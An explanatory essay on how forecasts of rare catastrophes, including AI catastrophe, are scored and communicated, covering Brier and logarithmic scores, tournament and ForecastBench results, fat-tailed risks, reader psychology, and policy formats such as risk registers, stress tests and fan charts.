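Forecasters usually receive one of two scores, and for both a lower number is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under both, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The worst Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score.

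| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.0010 | 6.91 |

Suppose two forecasters answer many independent questions about events that each have a true chance of 1%. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%. The second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.000099 when an event doesn't happen, and the first's is better by 0.0179 when it does. On average, the first forecaster leads by 0.000081 per question (0.01 × 0.0179 − 0.99 × 0.000099).

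That lead has a standard deviation of 0.0018 across questions, about 22 times its average. The standard error of the average over n questions is the standard deviation divided by √n. For the lead to equal two standard errors, √n has to be about 44, so the judge needs roughly 2,000 questions. Under the logarithmic score, the average lead is 0.014 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so about 1,100 questions are enough. The judge needs fewer questions with the logarithmic score because it penalizes the 0.1% forecast much more heavily when an event happens.

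A shorter test can easily favour the wrong forecaster. With 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who says 0.1% wins under both scores.

About 20 rare events have to happen before the Brier score can distinguish a correct forecaster from one whose probabilities are ten times too low. With the logarithmic score, the number is about 11. If each event has a true chance of 0.1%, that takes about 20,000 questions under the Brier score and 11,000 under the logarithmic score. The questions also have to be independent. 2,000 questions about next year's AI accidents would share so many causes that they would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because the first extinction would end the test.

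Narayanan and Kapoor give much larger numbers. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never goes below 1%. They calculate that a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that the first scores better. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences between the questions affect the scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and a judge could ask only those questions.

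Overestimates of small probabilities can be detected when there are hundreds of similar events to forecast. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because a true rate of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one could assemble 300 independent chances of extinction from AI.

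### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts have come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores 38 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year, out of 172 in total. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to results that then occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists them:

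| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

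An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so no single result proves anyone wrong. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, all four together would be 65 times as likely. But that figure probably overstates the evidence, because the results probably share a cause: language models improved faster than either group expected.

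There is only weak evidence that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction is also too low. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving very capable AI a 25% chance of arriving this century and extinction a 1.5% chance if it does. The benchmark results are evidence only about the 25%, because none of the 38 questions tested a forecast like the 1.5%. Even if very capable AI were certain to arrive, the estimate would rise only to 1.5%, half the experts' 3%.

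Forecasters also overestimated some outcomes. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, which is good evidence for using medians on questions like these.

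Superforecasters and experts had almost the same overall accuracy, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. With only 38 questions, the study could have missed a modest correlation, but its results give no reason to trust either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% over the other. The next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

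### Parity on ForecastBench

AI systems now have a forecasting record too. ForecastBench, which the same institute runs, compares them with superforecasters on dataset questions and market questions. Dataset questions come from regular series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and market questions come from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

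*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. It also notes that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices that model was shown. The institute acknowledges that the human baseline is old, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

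Even a perfectly fair comparison would reveal little about how well systems forecast rare events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in an earlier round. As in the worked example, a system that forecast 1% whenever the true chance was 0.1% would score only 0.000081 worse on average on each such question, which is less than a thousandth of 0.101. It could make up the loss by predicting interest rates slightly better.

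The kind of question also matters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters think AI does well where data are plentiful and poorly where data are sparse. A system that relies on market prices would also have little to copy on questions about extinction, since nobody could collect on a winning bet. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, its dashboard of AI models' risk forecasts, it cited the parity result as a reason to trust those forecasts. The result is a better reason to trust the dashboard's forecasts of small harms in the next year than its 6% forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050.

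### When the probability is right and the size is unknown

A forecaster whose probabilities pass every test may still know little about how bad a disaster would be. Taleb and Tetlock already disagreed about this in 2013, and the paper they wrote together that year did not settle it. During the pandemic, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) dismissed the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks as a "masquerade" in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*.

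Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answered that their tournaments never had that purpose. The organizers wanted to help intelligence analysts, so they chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that seemed 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, the average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of comparison groups. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect this advantage to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but say nobody knows how quickly.

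Taleb's objection is easiest to see with a Pareto tail, a standard model of a fat tail. Beyond some threshold K, the chance of a loss larger than x is

P(X > x) = P(X > K) × (K / x)^α

where α, the tail index, determines how quickly the tail thins. A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is above 1 and losses have no upper limit, the average loss beyond the threshold is K × α / (α − 1), as Taleb shows. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

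Suppose forecasters correctly give a 1% chance to a disaster that kills more than a million people. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the figures below count any outcome above eight billion deaths as eight billion.

| Tail index α | Average deaths if the disaster happens | Expected deaths | Chance of over 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 million | 15,000 | 1 in 100 million |
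| 2 | 2 million | 20,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1.5 | 3 million | 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 10 million | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 178 million | 1.8 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The 1% forecast is correct in every row, so the forecasters would get the same expected tournament score in each, even though expected deaths are about 120 times higher in the last row than in the first. The fat-tailed rows are plausible, because Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite an estimate of α below 1 for pandemic deaths.

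Taleb and colleagues added in 2023 that with a fat tail, a small error in a probability can become a huge error in the estimated size of an event. Suppose a planner asks which death toll has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and forecasters mistakenly give the toll that has a 0.1% chance. Their answer is about twice the correct toll if α is 3, and 100 times the correct toll if α is 0.5.

A tournament could also include a question about 100 million deaths, since the probability of that many deaths differs in every row. But telling the last two rows apart means distinguishing a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, which by the arithmetic above takes about 20,000 independent questions under the Brier score.

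The problem remains even when forecasters give a whole distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no scoring function makes the true tail index a forecaster's single best report. It also proves that distributions with very different tails can get almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule (one that rewards honesty). For example, if a forecaster added a one-in-a-million chance of a loss a billion times the usual size, the expected loss would rise by about 1,000 times the usual loss, but the expected Brier score for any single threshold would change by at most one trillionth.

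*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens this result and argues that proper scoring rules offer no benefit for comparing tails. Some scores focus on extremes, but *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

Taleb's alternative is extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a tail from the largest events on record. The Dutch use it to decide how high to build their dykes. Pandemics and wars also have long records, but AI has only a short history of comparatively small incidents. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, which we can observe. This could work if large AI disasters are bigger versions of small ones, but a tail fitted to present-day fraud and accidents might not reflect the main danger at all if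 that danger is people losing control of systems far more capable than today's.

Tetlock and colleagues add that Taleb's approach also needs probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some warnings of ruin are frivolous, and limit their call for precaution to systemic risks with fat tails. But people have told worst-case stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and nobody can decide which stories to ignore without judging how likely they are. This is a good reply, but it shows only that governments need such judgments, not that anyone makes them well.

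The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities change decisions. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if warning signs had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. If preparing costs a thirtieth of the loss it prevents, it is worth doing when the chance is above about 3.3%, so going from 1% to 10% would change the decision, but going from 15% to 17% wouldn't. The difference between 1% and 10% is also much easier to check than most tail forecasts. When the true chance is 10%, a judge using the Brier score needs only about 180 independent questions to tell a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 1%.

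## What readers understand from ranges, words and charts

A president can respond to a rise in the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% only if the briefing makes that clear. Psychologists have tested how people read probabilistic forecasts, mostly with climate projections, floods and bus times. None of the experiments below used a forecast about AI, and only a few involved unprecedented events or probabilities under 5%, so applying their results to AI catastrophes takes some guesswork.

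### What "very unlikely" means to a reader

The IPCC gives each of seven phrases a fixed range of probabilities. "Unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. If the chance of a disaster rose from 1% to 9%, an author using this scale could still call it "very unlikely".

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community understood four of the IPCC's phrases for probability. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, others could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

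| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |

When a sentence gave no numbers, readers' median interpretation was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If a catastrophe has a 2% chance and a report calls it only "very unlikely", a reader might therefore imagine a risk 16 times as high. The IPCC's table of definitions hardly helped. Among people who could open it, 7.5% gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 4.6% of those who couldn't.

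The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion. To balance the phrases, the researchers rewrote several sentences as double negatives, such as one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. One "very unlikely" sentence without a double negative concerned an abrupt change in ocean circulation this century, the closest example in the experiment to an unprecedented disaster.

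A larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), about 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" fell within the IPCC's range when people saw the phrase alone, and about 32% did when they saw the numbers with it. Fordham University also describes a doubling for the most extreme phrases. Even with the numbers in the sentence, about two thirds of the estimates for "very unlikely" fell outside that range. Some people may have given their own opinion of the claim rather than the IPCC's.

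Budescu also recommends redefining the phrases to match ordinary usage. Definitions based on American answers matched about 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions. Redefinition has a drawback for catastrophes, however. Budescu considers the IPCC's range for "very unlikely" much too narrow, but a wider range would cover risks that differ even more in probability, which would make the numbers beside the phrase more important.

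### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Readers can overestimate the probability a phrase is meant to convey and still dismiss the event. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people, which mainly compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small probability" and "a small possibility".

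In one experiment, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. But when they had to complete a flood forecast by choosing a reason, 97% chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen if the forecast called it "unlikely". Only 20% did so if the forecast gave "a small possibility" of a flood.

The same people saw a chart of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, and chose an amount to complete a sentence. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model predicted, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". If a forecaster calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely", meaning that a few plausible scenarios lead to it, readers could think that none do.

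In another experiment, 802 people each received one of four statements, all attributed to the IPCC and describing the same chance of 3°C of warming. They estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with the statement, and reported whether it drew their attention to the warming happening or not happening.

| Statement | Scientists who would agree | Readers who focused on it happening |
|---|---|---|
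| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The last statement did no better than the first. That is a bad sign for credible intervals, which also give only the range where the outcome will probably fall, so readers have to infer that the outcome could fall outside that range.

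Wording has a limited effect, though. The four statements made people about equally concerned. In another experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely", but the choice of phrase had little or no effect on perceived agreement when the projected change was larger than people already expected. An AI catastrophe is probably worse than most readers expect, so the choice of phrase may matter less in forecasts of one. The phrases also stood for chances of roughly 10% to 33%, well above the LEAP panel's 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050.

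These results all concern what people understood or felt. Juanchich and colleagues also cite evidence about decisions. In an earlier computer game, players were less likely to evacuate if they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than if they read that there was "a small probability" of one.

### Small numbers need comparisons

A number is more precise than a phrase, but few people have a feel for the difference between 0.3% and 0.03%. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and compared it with other risks, such as death in a car accident, to test whether they could tell which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich information about context to do this.

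Without a comparison, people may judge a number by how large it looks on its own scale. *High Stakes Decision Making*, a 2001 review by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one group valued airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives, and other groups valued equipment that would save a percentage of those 150. People valued saving 98% of the lives more highly than saving all of them, apparently because 98% sounds excellent and 150 is hard to judge alone. By the same logic, a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies looks tiny on a scale that runs to 100%.

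Comparisons can mislead too. A 2% risk of a global disaster is 6,000 times a person's lifetime risk of death by lightning, but that ratio compares a disaster for the whole world with the death of one person. Lightning was one of the examples Karger's graduates saw before their median estimate of extinction risk fell to 1 in 15 million.

Writing a risk as a count instead of a percentage also changes how people read it. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when the risk of violence was given as 20 out of every 100 similar patients, compared with 21% when it was given as 20%. A count probably makes it easier to picture someone getting hurt. Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people also judge a medical risk to be greater when it is written as "1 in X" than as an equivalent ratio with larger numbers, although later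 replications found a smaller effect. The risks in these studies are larger than those in most forecasts of AI catastrophe, and a risk of 1 in 15 million is hard for anyone to picture.

### One year or thirty

People often respond more to a small yearly risk when they see what it adds up to. Kunreuther and colleagues report that managers take an earthquake risk more seriously if they hear that it is 1 in 4 over the 25-year life of a plant than if they hear that it is 1 in 100 a year. (The exact figure over 25 years is 22%.)

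*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested this on decisions involving real money. In its main flood experiment, 2,076 people decided in each of 15 rounds whether to pay 450 units of a fictional currency for insurance against a 1% chance of losing 45,000. Each participant had a 1-in-100 chance of receiving the payoff from one of their rounds, which could be about $95. Half read that the risk of a flood was 1% a year, and the others read that the chance of at least one flood in 30 years was 26%, which is the same risk (1 − 0.99³⁰).

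In the first round, about 62% of the people who saw the yearly figure bought insurance. The 30-year figure raised that share by 15 percentage points. The difference persisted over the 15 rounds, even though people saw after each one whether a flood had happened. Among 1,019 people who lived in flood-prone areas, the 30-year figure raised the share by only 6 points, from 72%.

The insurance cost exactly the expected loss (1% of 45,000), so someone who cares only about averages would have no reason to prefer either option, and the extra buyers did not necessarily make a better choice. The experiment shows that people act differently when the same risk is described differently, and it is among the few to show this at a probability as low as 1%.

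Stating a risk over a longer period has to make the number big enough to notice. Chicago Booth notes in a summary of the research that turning a yearly risk of 0.1% into 1% over a decade may not be enough, and that insurers might instead use the 18% chance over 200 years. However, Chaudhry and colleagues found that people take some account of the period, responding less to a given probability when it covers a longer time.

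A short-term forecast of AI catastrophe can't always be converted into a long-term one by compounding. The median forecast on the AIRO dashboard was 0.01% for the next 12 months and 12.3% by 2100. A constant 0.01% a year would add up to only 0.7% by 2100, so most of the 12.3% comes from the rise in yearly risk that the models forecast. A reader who saw only the 12-month figure would miss that rise, even if they compounded the probability correctly.

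### When people ignore a small risk

Psychologists have found that people exaggerate small probabilities in some cases and neglect them in others, depending partly on how they learn about them. People often give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its exact probability in the description of a gamble. They tend to give it too little when they learn from experience, because most people haven't experienced a given rare disaster. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a typical cycle in which people ignore a hazard before a disaster, pay close attention afterwards, and forget about it again after some years without another.

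Some people also treat any probability below a personal threshold as zero. In laboratory insurance experiments, many participants bid nothing for cover against an unlikely loss. Others never consider the probability. Kunreuther and colleagues cite a study of risky management decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities.

People who ignore probability can also overreact. If the mere existence of a danger frightens them, they may pay to remove it whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 2,000. Worry seems to make people attend to less likely risks, so the same person could ignore a 1% yearly flood risk and be terrified of something far less likely.

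AI has some of the conditions for each error. People use AI systems every day without disaster, which should encourage them to neglect the risk, while stories of machines killing everyone are vivid enough to encourage exaggeration. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger for a reader who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe. It may well differ between readers. If so, a clearer presentation would have to make some people more worried and others less.

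### The edge of the picture

Charts can make an interval's boundary seem more important than it is. The US National Hurricane Center draws its forecast cone so that the centre of the storm should stay inside it about two thirds of the time. Research in Florida after the 2004 hurricane season by Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people often misunderstood the cone, for example by assuming that places outside it were safe. The cone shows only where the centre might go, so a town outside it can still get the storm's wind and rain. Other viewers think the cone widens because the storm will grow, when it widens because the forecast is less certain for later days.

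Error bars can mislead readers too. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared bars showing the precision of an average with wider bars showing the spread of individual outcomes. People who saw the narrower bars overestimated how much a treatment would help and were willing to pay more for it. The band around AI Impacts' pooled timeline also shows the precision of an average.

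One alternative is a quantile dotplot, which replaces a smooth curve with a small number of equally likely dots that people can count. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) tested comprehension in *When (ish) is My Bus?* and found that people's probability estimates varied somewhat less with dotplots than with smooth curves. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paying people according to how well they chose when to catch a bus. People who saw 50-dot plots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time.

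A dot plot with too few dots can overstate the risk of a rare catastrophe or leave it out. In a plot with 20 dots, each dot stands for 5% of the probability, and the highest is usually placed at the 97.5th percentile. For the forecaster in the worked example, who gives a 3% chance to a loss of 100, that dot would be at 100, and a reader who counted dots would see a 5% risk. If the forecaster gave the catastrophe a 2% chance, the highest dot would fall among the ordinary losses, and the chart would not show the catastrophe at all. A plot with 100 dots would show three dots at 100 for the 3% forecast and two for the 2% forecast.

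Another approach is to animate the forecast, with each frame showing one possible outcome. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) also tested comprehension, in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering*. People who watched the animation compared two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately than people who saw error bars or violin plots. For most questions about a single quantity, the animation was no better than error bars.

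An animation, like experience, can leave people unaware of a rare outcome because they may never see it. Someone who watches 50 random frames has a 22% chance of missing a catastrophe with a 3% probability, and a 36% chance of missing one with a 2% probability. A viewer who misses it may be more reassured than someone who only read the number. A designer could show the catastrophe in the right proportion of frames, but the viewer would still have to watch for a while.

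### Climate negotiators and their own forecasts

Most of these experiments tested members of the public rather than policymakers. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues questioned 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. More than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

The policymakers first gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. The researchers then described a path for future emissions and showed the policymakers what 30 climate models forecast for it, using one of three charts. The simplest chart had a box covering the middle 90% of the forecasts, with a line at the mean. The second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third showed a dot for every model. The policymakers then gave new probabilities, assuming that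 emissions followed the path.

Only 19% adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards them, but on average people's new answers stayed closer to their original opinions than to the forecasts. Negotiators changed their answers less than the other policymakers, perhaps because their opinions reflected their countries' bargaining positions. Some may also have doubted the emissions path and answered for the one they expected, although they were asked to take it as given.

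The chart that showed every model brought policymakers' answers closer to the forecasts, except in the hot tail, the range above 4°C. That range matters most here because it is the only one on the dangerous end with no upper limit.

The experiment also treats answers closer to the models' forecasts as better, which is a doubtful standard for a tail. The spread of the 30 models is not a full probability distribution, since all of them may leave out the same process. Bosetti and colleagues argue that someone without special knowledge should adopt the forecasts. But a policymaker who gave warming above 4°C a higher probability than the share of models forecasting it may have misunderstood the chart, or may have sensibly allowed for what the models could be missing.

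The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than a hundred European MBA students who had prepared for a simulated climate negotiation. The students started with opinions similar to the policymakers' but moved further towards the models, and the choice of chart made no significant difference. A format that works on students might therefore fail with policymakers, or the reverse. Only 18% of the policymakers gave four initial probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest.

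### What a range costs in trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Their five experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and covered topics such as immigration and global warming. Some people saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement in words that the true value could be higher or lower.

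People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the figures and their sources. Most of that reduction came from the verbal statements, and numerical ranges had very little effect. This is good evidence against hiding a range, at least for facts such as how many people migrated last year. Forecasts of catastrophe are different because readers can't expect anyone to look up the answer later, and they might see a range such as 0.1% to 30% as an admission of ignorance.

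The results for climate forecasts are mixed. The policymakers in Paris found all three charts equally credible, including the one that showed how much the models disagreed. In the experiment on 3°C of warming, readers who saw "a 10–33% probability" thought more scientists would agree than readers who saw "unlikely" did. But Juanchich and colleagues cite research in which people perceived climate scientists' wide prediction intervals as less certain, although wide intervals are more likely to contain the outcome. A forecaster who widens an interval from "0.31 to 4.4" to "0.24 to 100" to include a catastrophe may therefore sound less sure.

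## Ways to report tail risk to policymakers

Forecasters who worry that a very wide interval will make them seem unsure can report the tail separately. Engineers, emergency planners and central banks have done this for decades. Some of their formats give the probability of the bad outcome, while others only describe it.

### Tables and curves of harm

An exceedance table gives the chance that harm reaches each of several thresholds by each of several dates. LEAP's ninth wave covered two thresholds for harm from AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute's medians can fill in part of such a table. The figures for 2031 and 2035 are approximate because they combine the 62% with the experts' separate forecast of when such an event would happen.

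| Harm caused by AI | Around 2030 | 2035 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 16% (by 2031) | 31% | 62% | not reported |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 0.3% (by 2030) | not reported | 2% | 5% |

A minister can see from this that the experts expect a serious AI accident and think a global disaster is unlikely. But the thresholds are so far apart that the minister can't tell how likely the experts think a disaster between them is. If the experts answered consistently, their median probability of an AI disaster that kills more than a million people by 2050 could be anywhere from 2% to 62%.

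The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard fills some of that gap. Its forecasts range from six months ahead to 2100 and cover global catastrophe, human disempowerment, and the cumulative harm from epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. The institute points out that AI models can forecast many more thresholds and dates than a human panel because they don't get tired. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A series of cyberattacks that caused $220 billion in damage and killed nobody would cross it, so readers can't treat the result as a forecast of deaths.

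Industrial safety uses a continuous version of this table called the frequency–severity curve. Analysts list the accidents that could happen at a plant and estimate how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. For every number N, they add up the yearly frequencies of the accidents that would kill at least N people, and plot the totals on logarithmic axes. The reader sees the whole tail and how quickly it thins, and a regulator can draw a limit on the same chart.

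The curve leaves out any accident the analysts didn't think of, and drawing it as a thin line makes the estimates look more certain than they are. The Reactor Safety Study, written for US nuclear regulators in 1975, used such curves to compare a hundred reactors with other hazards, including meteorites. In 1978, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The regulators withdrew their endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, about two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

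### The reasonable worst case

For each risk in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), officials describe a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" instead of a curve. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the approach is meant to stop officials from comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

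Officials then place the scenario in one of five likelihood bands and score its impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood covers the next five years, or two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks. The impact score depends on the most severe of seven kinds of harm. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, gets a likelihood of 5–25% and the top impact score.

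A reasonable worst case leaves out the far tail by definition, and officials can set the cutoff in the wrong place. In the UK's 2017 risk register, the scenario for a new infectious disease other than flu was several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In July 2024 the Covid-19 inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk. The 2026 register's pandemic scenario is much worse than the 2017 scenario for a new disease, but the register still relies on reasonable worst cases.

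The likelihood bands also lose information at the bottom, where the lowest band, "below 0.2%", covers both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. The verbal labels are vaguer still. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the register's scale uses "remote chance" for everything up to 5%, which covers three of the five bands. The scale describes 5–25% as "highly unlikely", so that is the official description of the pandemic's likelihood.

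The register doesn't score AI as a separate risk. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, one that does damage over many years, and assesses it by a different method. If officials scored LEAP's catastrophe on the register, the median probability of 0.3% by 2030 would put it in the second-lowest likelihood band, with the top impact score. It would drop to the lowest band if they assumed slow AI progress, and reach the border of the middle band if they assumed rapid progress. The chart covers only the next five years, so it would leave out the 2% probability by 2050.

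### Storylines and stress tests

The IPCC's 2021 report uses the term "low-likelihood, high-impact" for outcomes whose probability is low or not well known. It describes them through storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how they could happen. With very high emissions, for example, the IPCC expected the sea to rise by roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough.

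An engineer can use the 2-metre figure to design a flood barrier, but a finance minister deciding whether to pay for the barrier also needs to know roughly how likely that outcome is. "Cannot rule out" could describe a chance of 10% or of 0.01%. Still, the storyline lets scientists keep the outcome in the report without inventing a probability.

Bank regulators also leave out the probability, but they calculate the consequences in detail. In a stress test, the regulator invents a severe recession and works out how much each bank would lose. The US Federal Reserve's 2024 scenario had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by 36%. The Fed projected that 31 large banks would lose nearly $685 billion in total, and that all of them would stay above the minimum capital requirements. Readers learn clearly whether the banks would survive that recession, but not whether they would survive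 a different one. The main scenario published in February 2023 had short-term interest rates falling almost to zero. A month later Silicon Valley Bank, which was not among the banks tested, failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds.

A stress test is useful when a policymaker wants to know whether defences against an AI risk would hold. A health ministry could test its hospitals against an engineered pandemic without agreeing on how likely one is, but it would need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend.

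### The Bank of England drops its central forecast, then brings it back

For about three decades, before it changed how it reports uncertainty, the Bank of England showed its forecasts as fan charts, with shaded bands spreading out from the most likely path. The bands covered 90% of outcomes, so the charts left the most extreme 10% blank.

The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after inflation rose far above its predictions. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, explains that staff based the charts on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen, narrow or tilt the fan to match its view of the risks. Bernanke found little data or analysis behind these adjustments and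 thought they conveyed "a false sense of precision". Most of the journalists and market participants interviewed for the review said the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and the media rarely showed them.

Bernanke advised the Bank of England to drop its fan charts and instead publish its record of past errors, describe the main risks in words and add selected scenarios to the central forecast. He also advised it to stop publishing mean forecasts, which it calculated from the width and tilt of the fans. The mean rose above the most likely path when the committee saw a bigger risk of high inflation, so dropping it would remove a number that reflected the tail. Bernanke argued that a mean derived from ad hoc adjustments adds little to a plain statement of the risks. The same objection applies to means calculated from guesses about AI.

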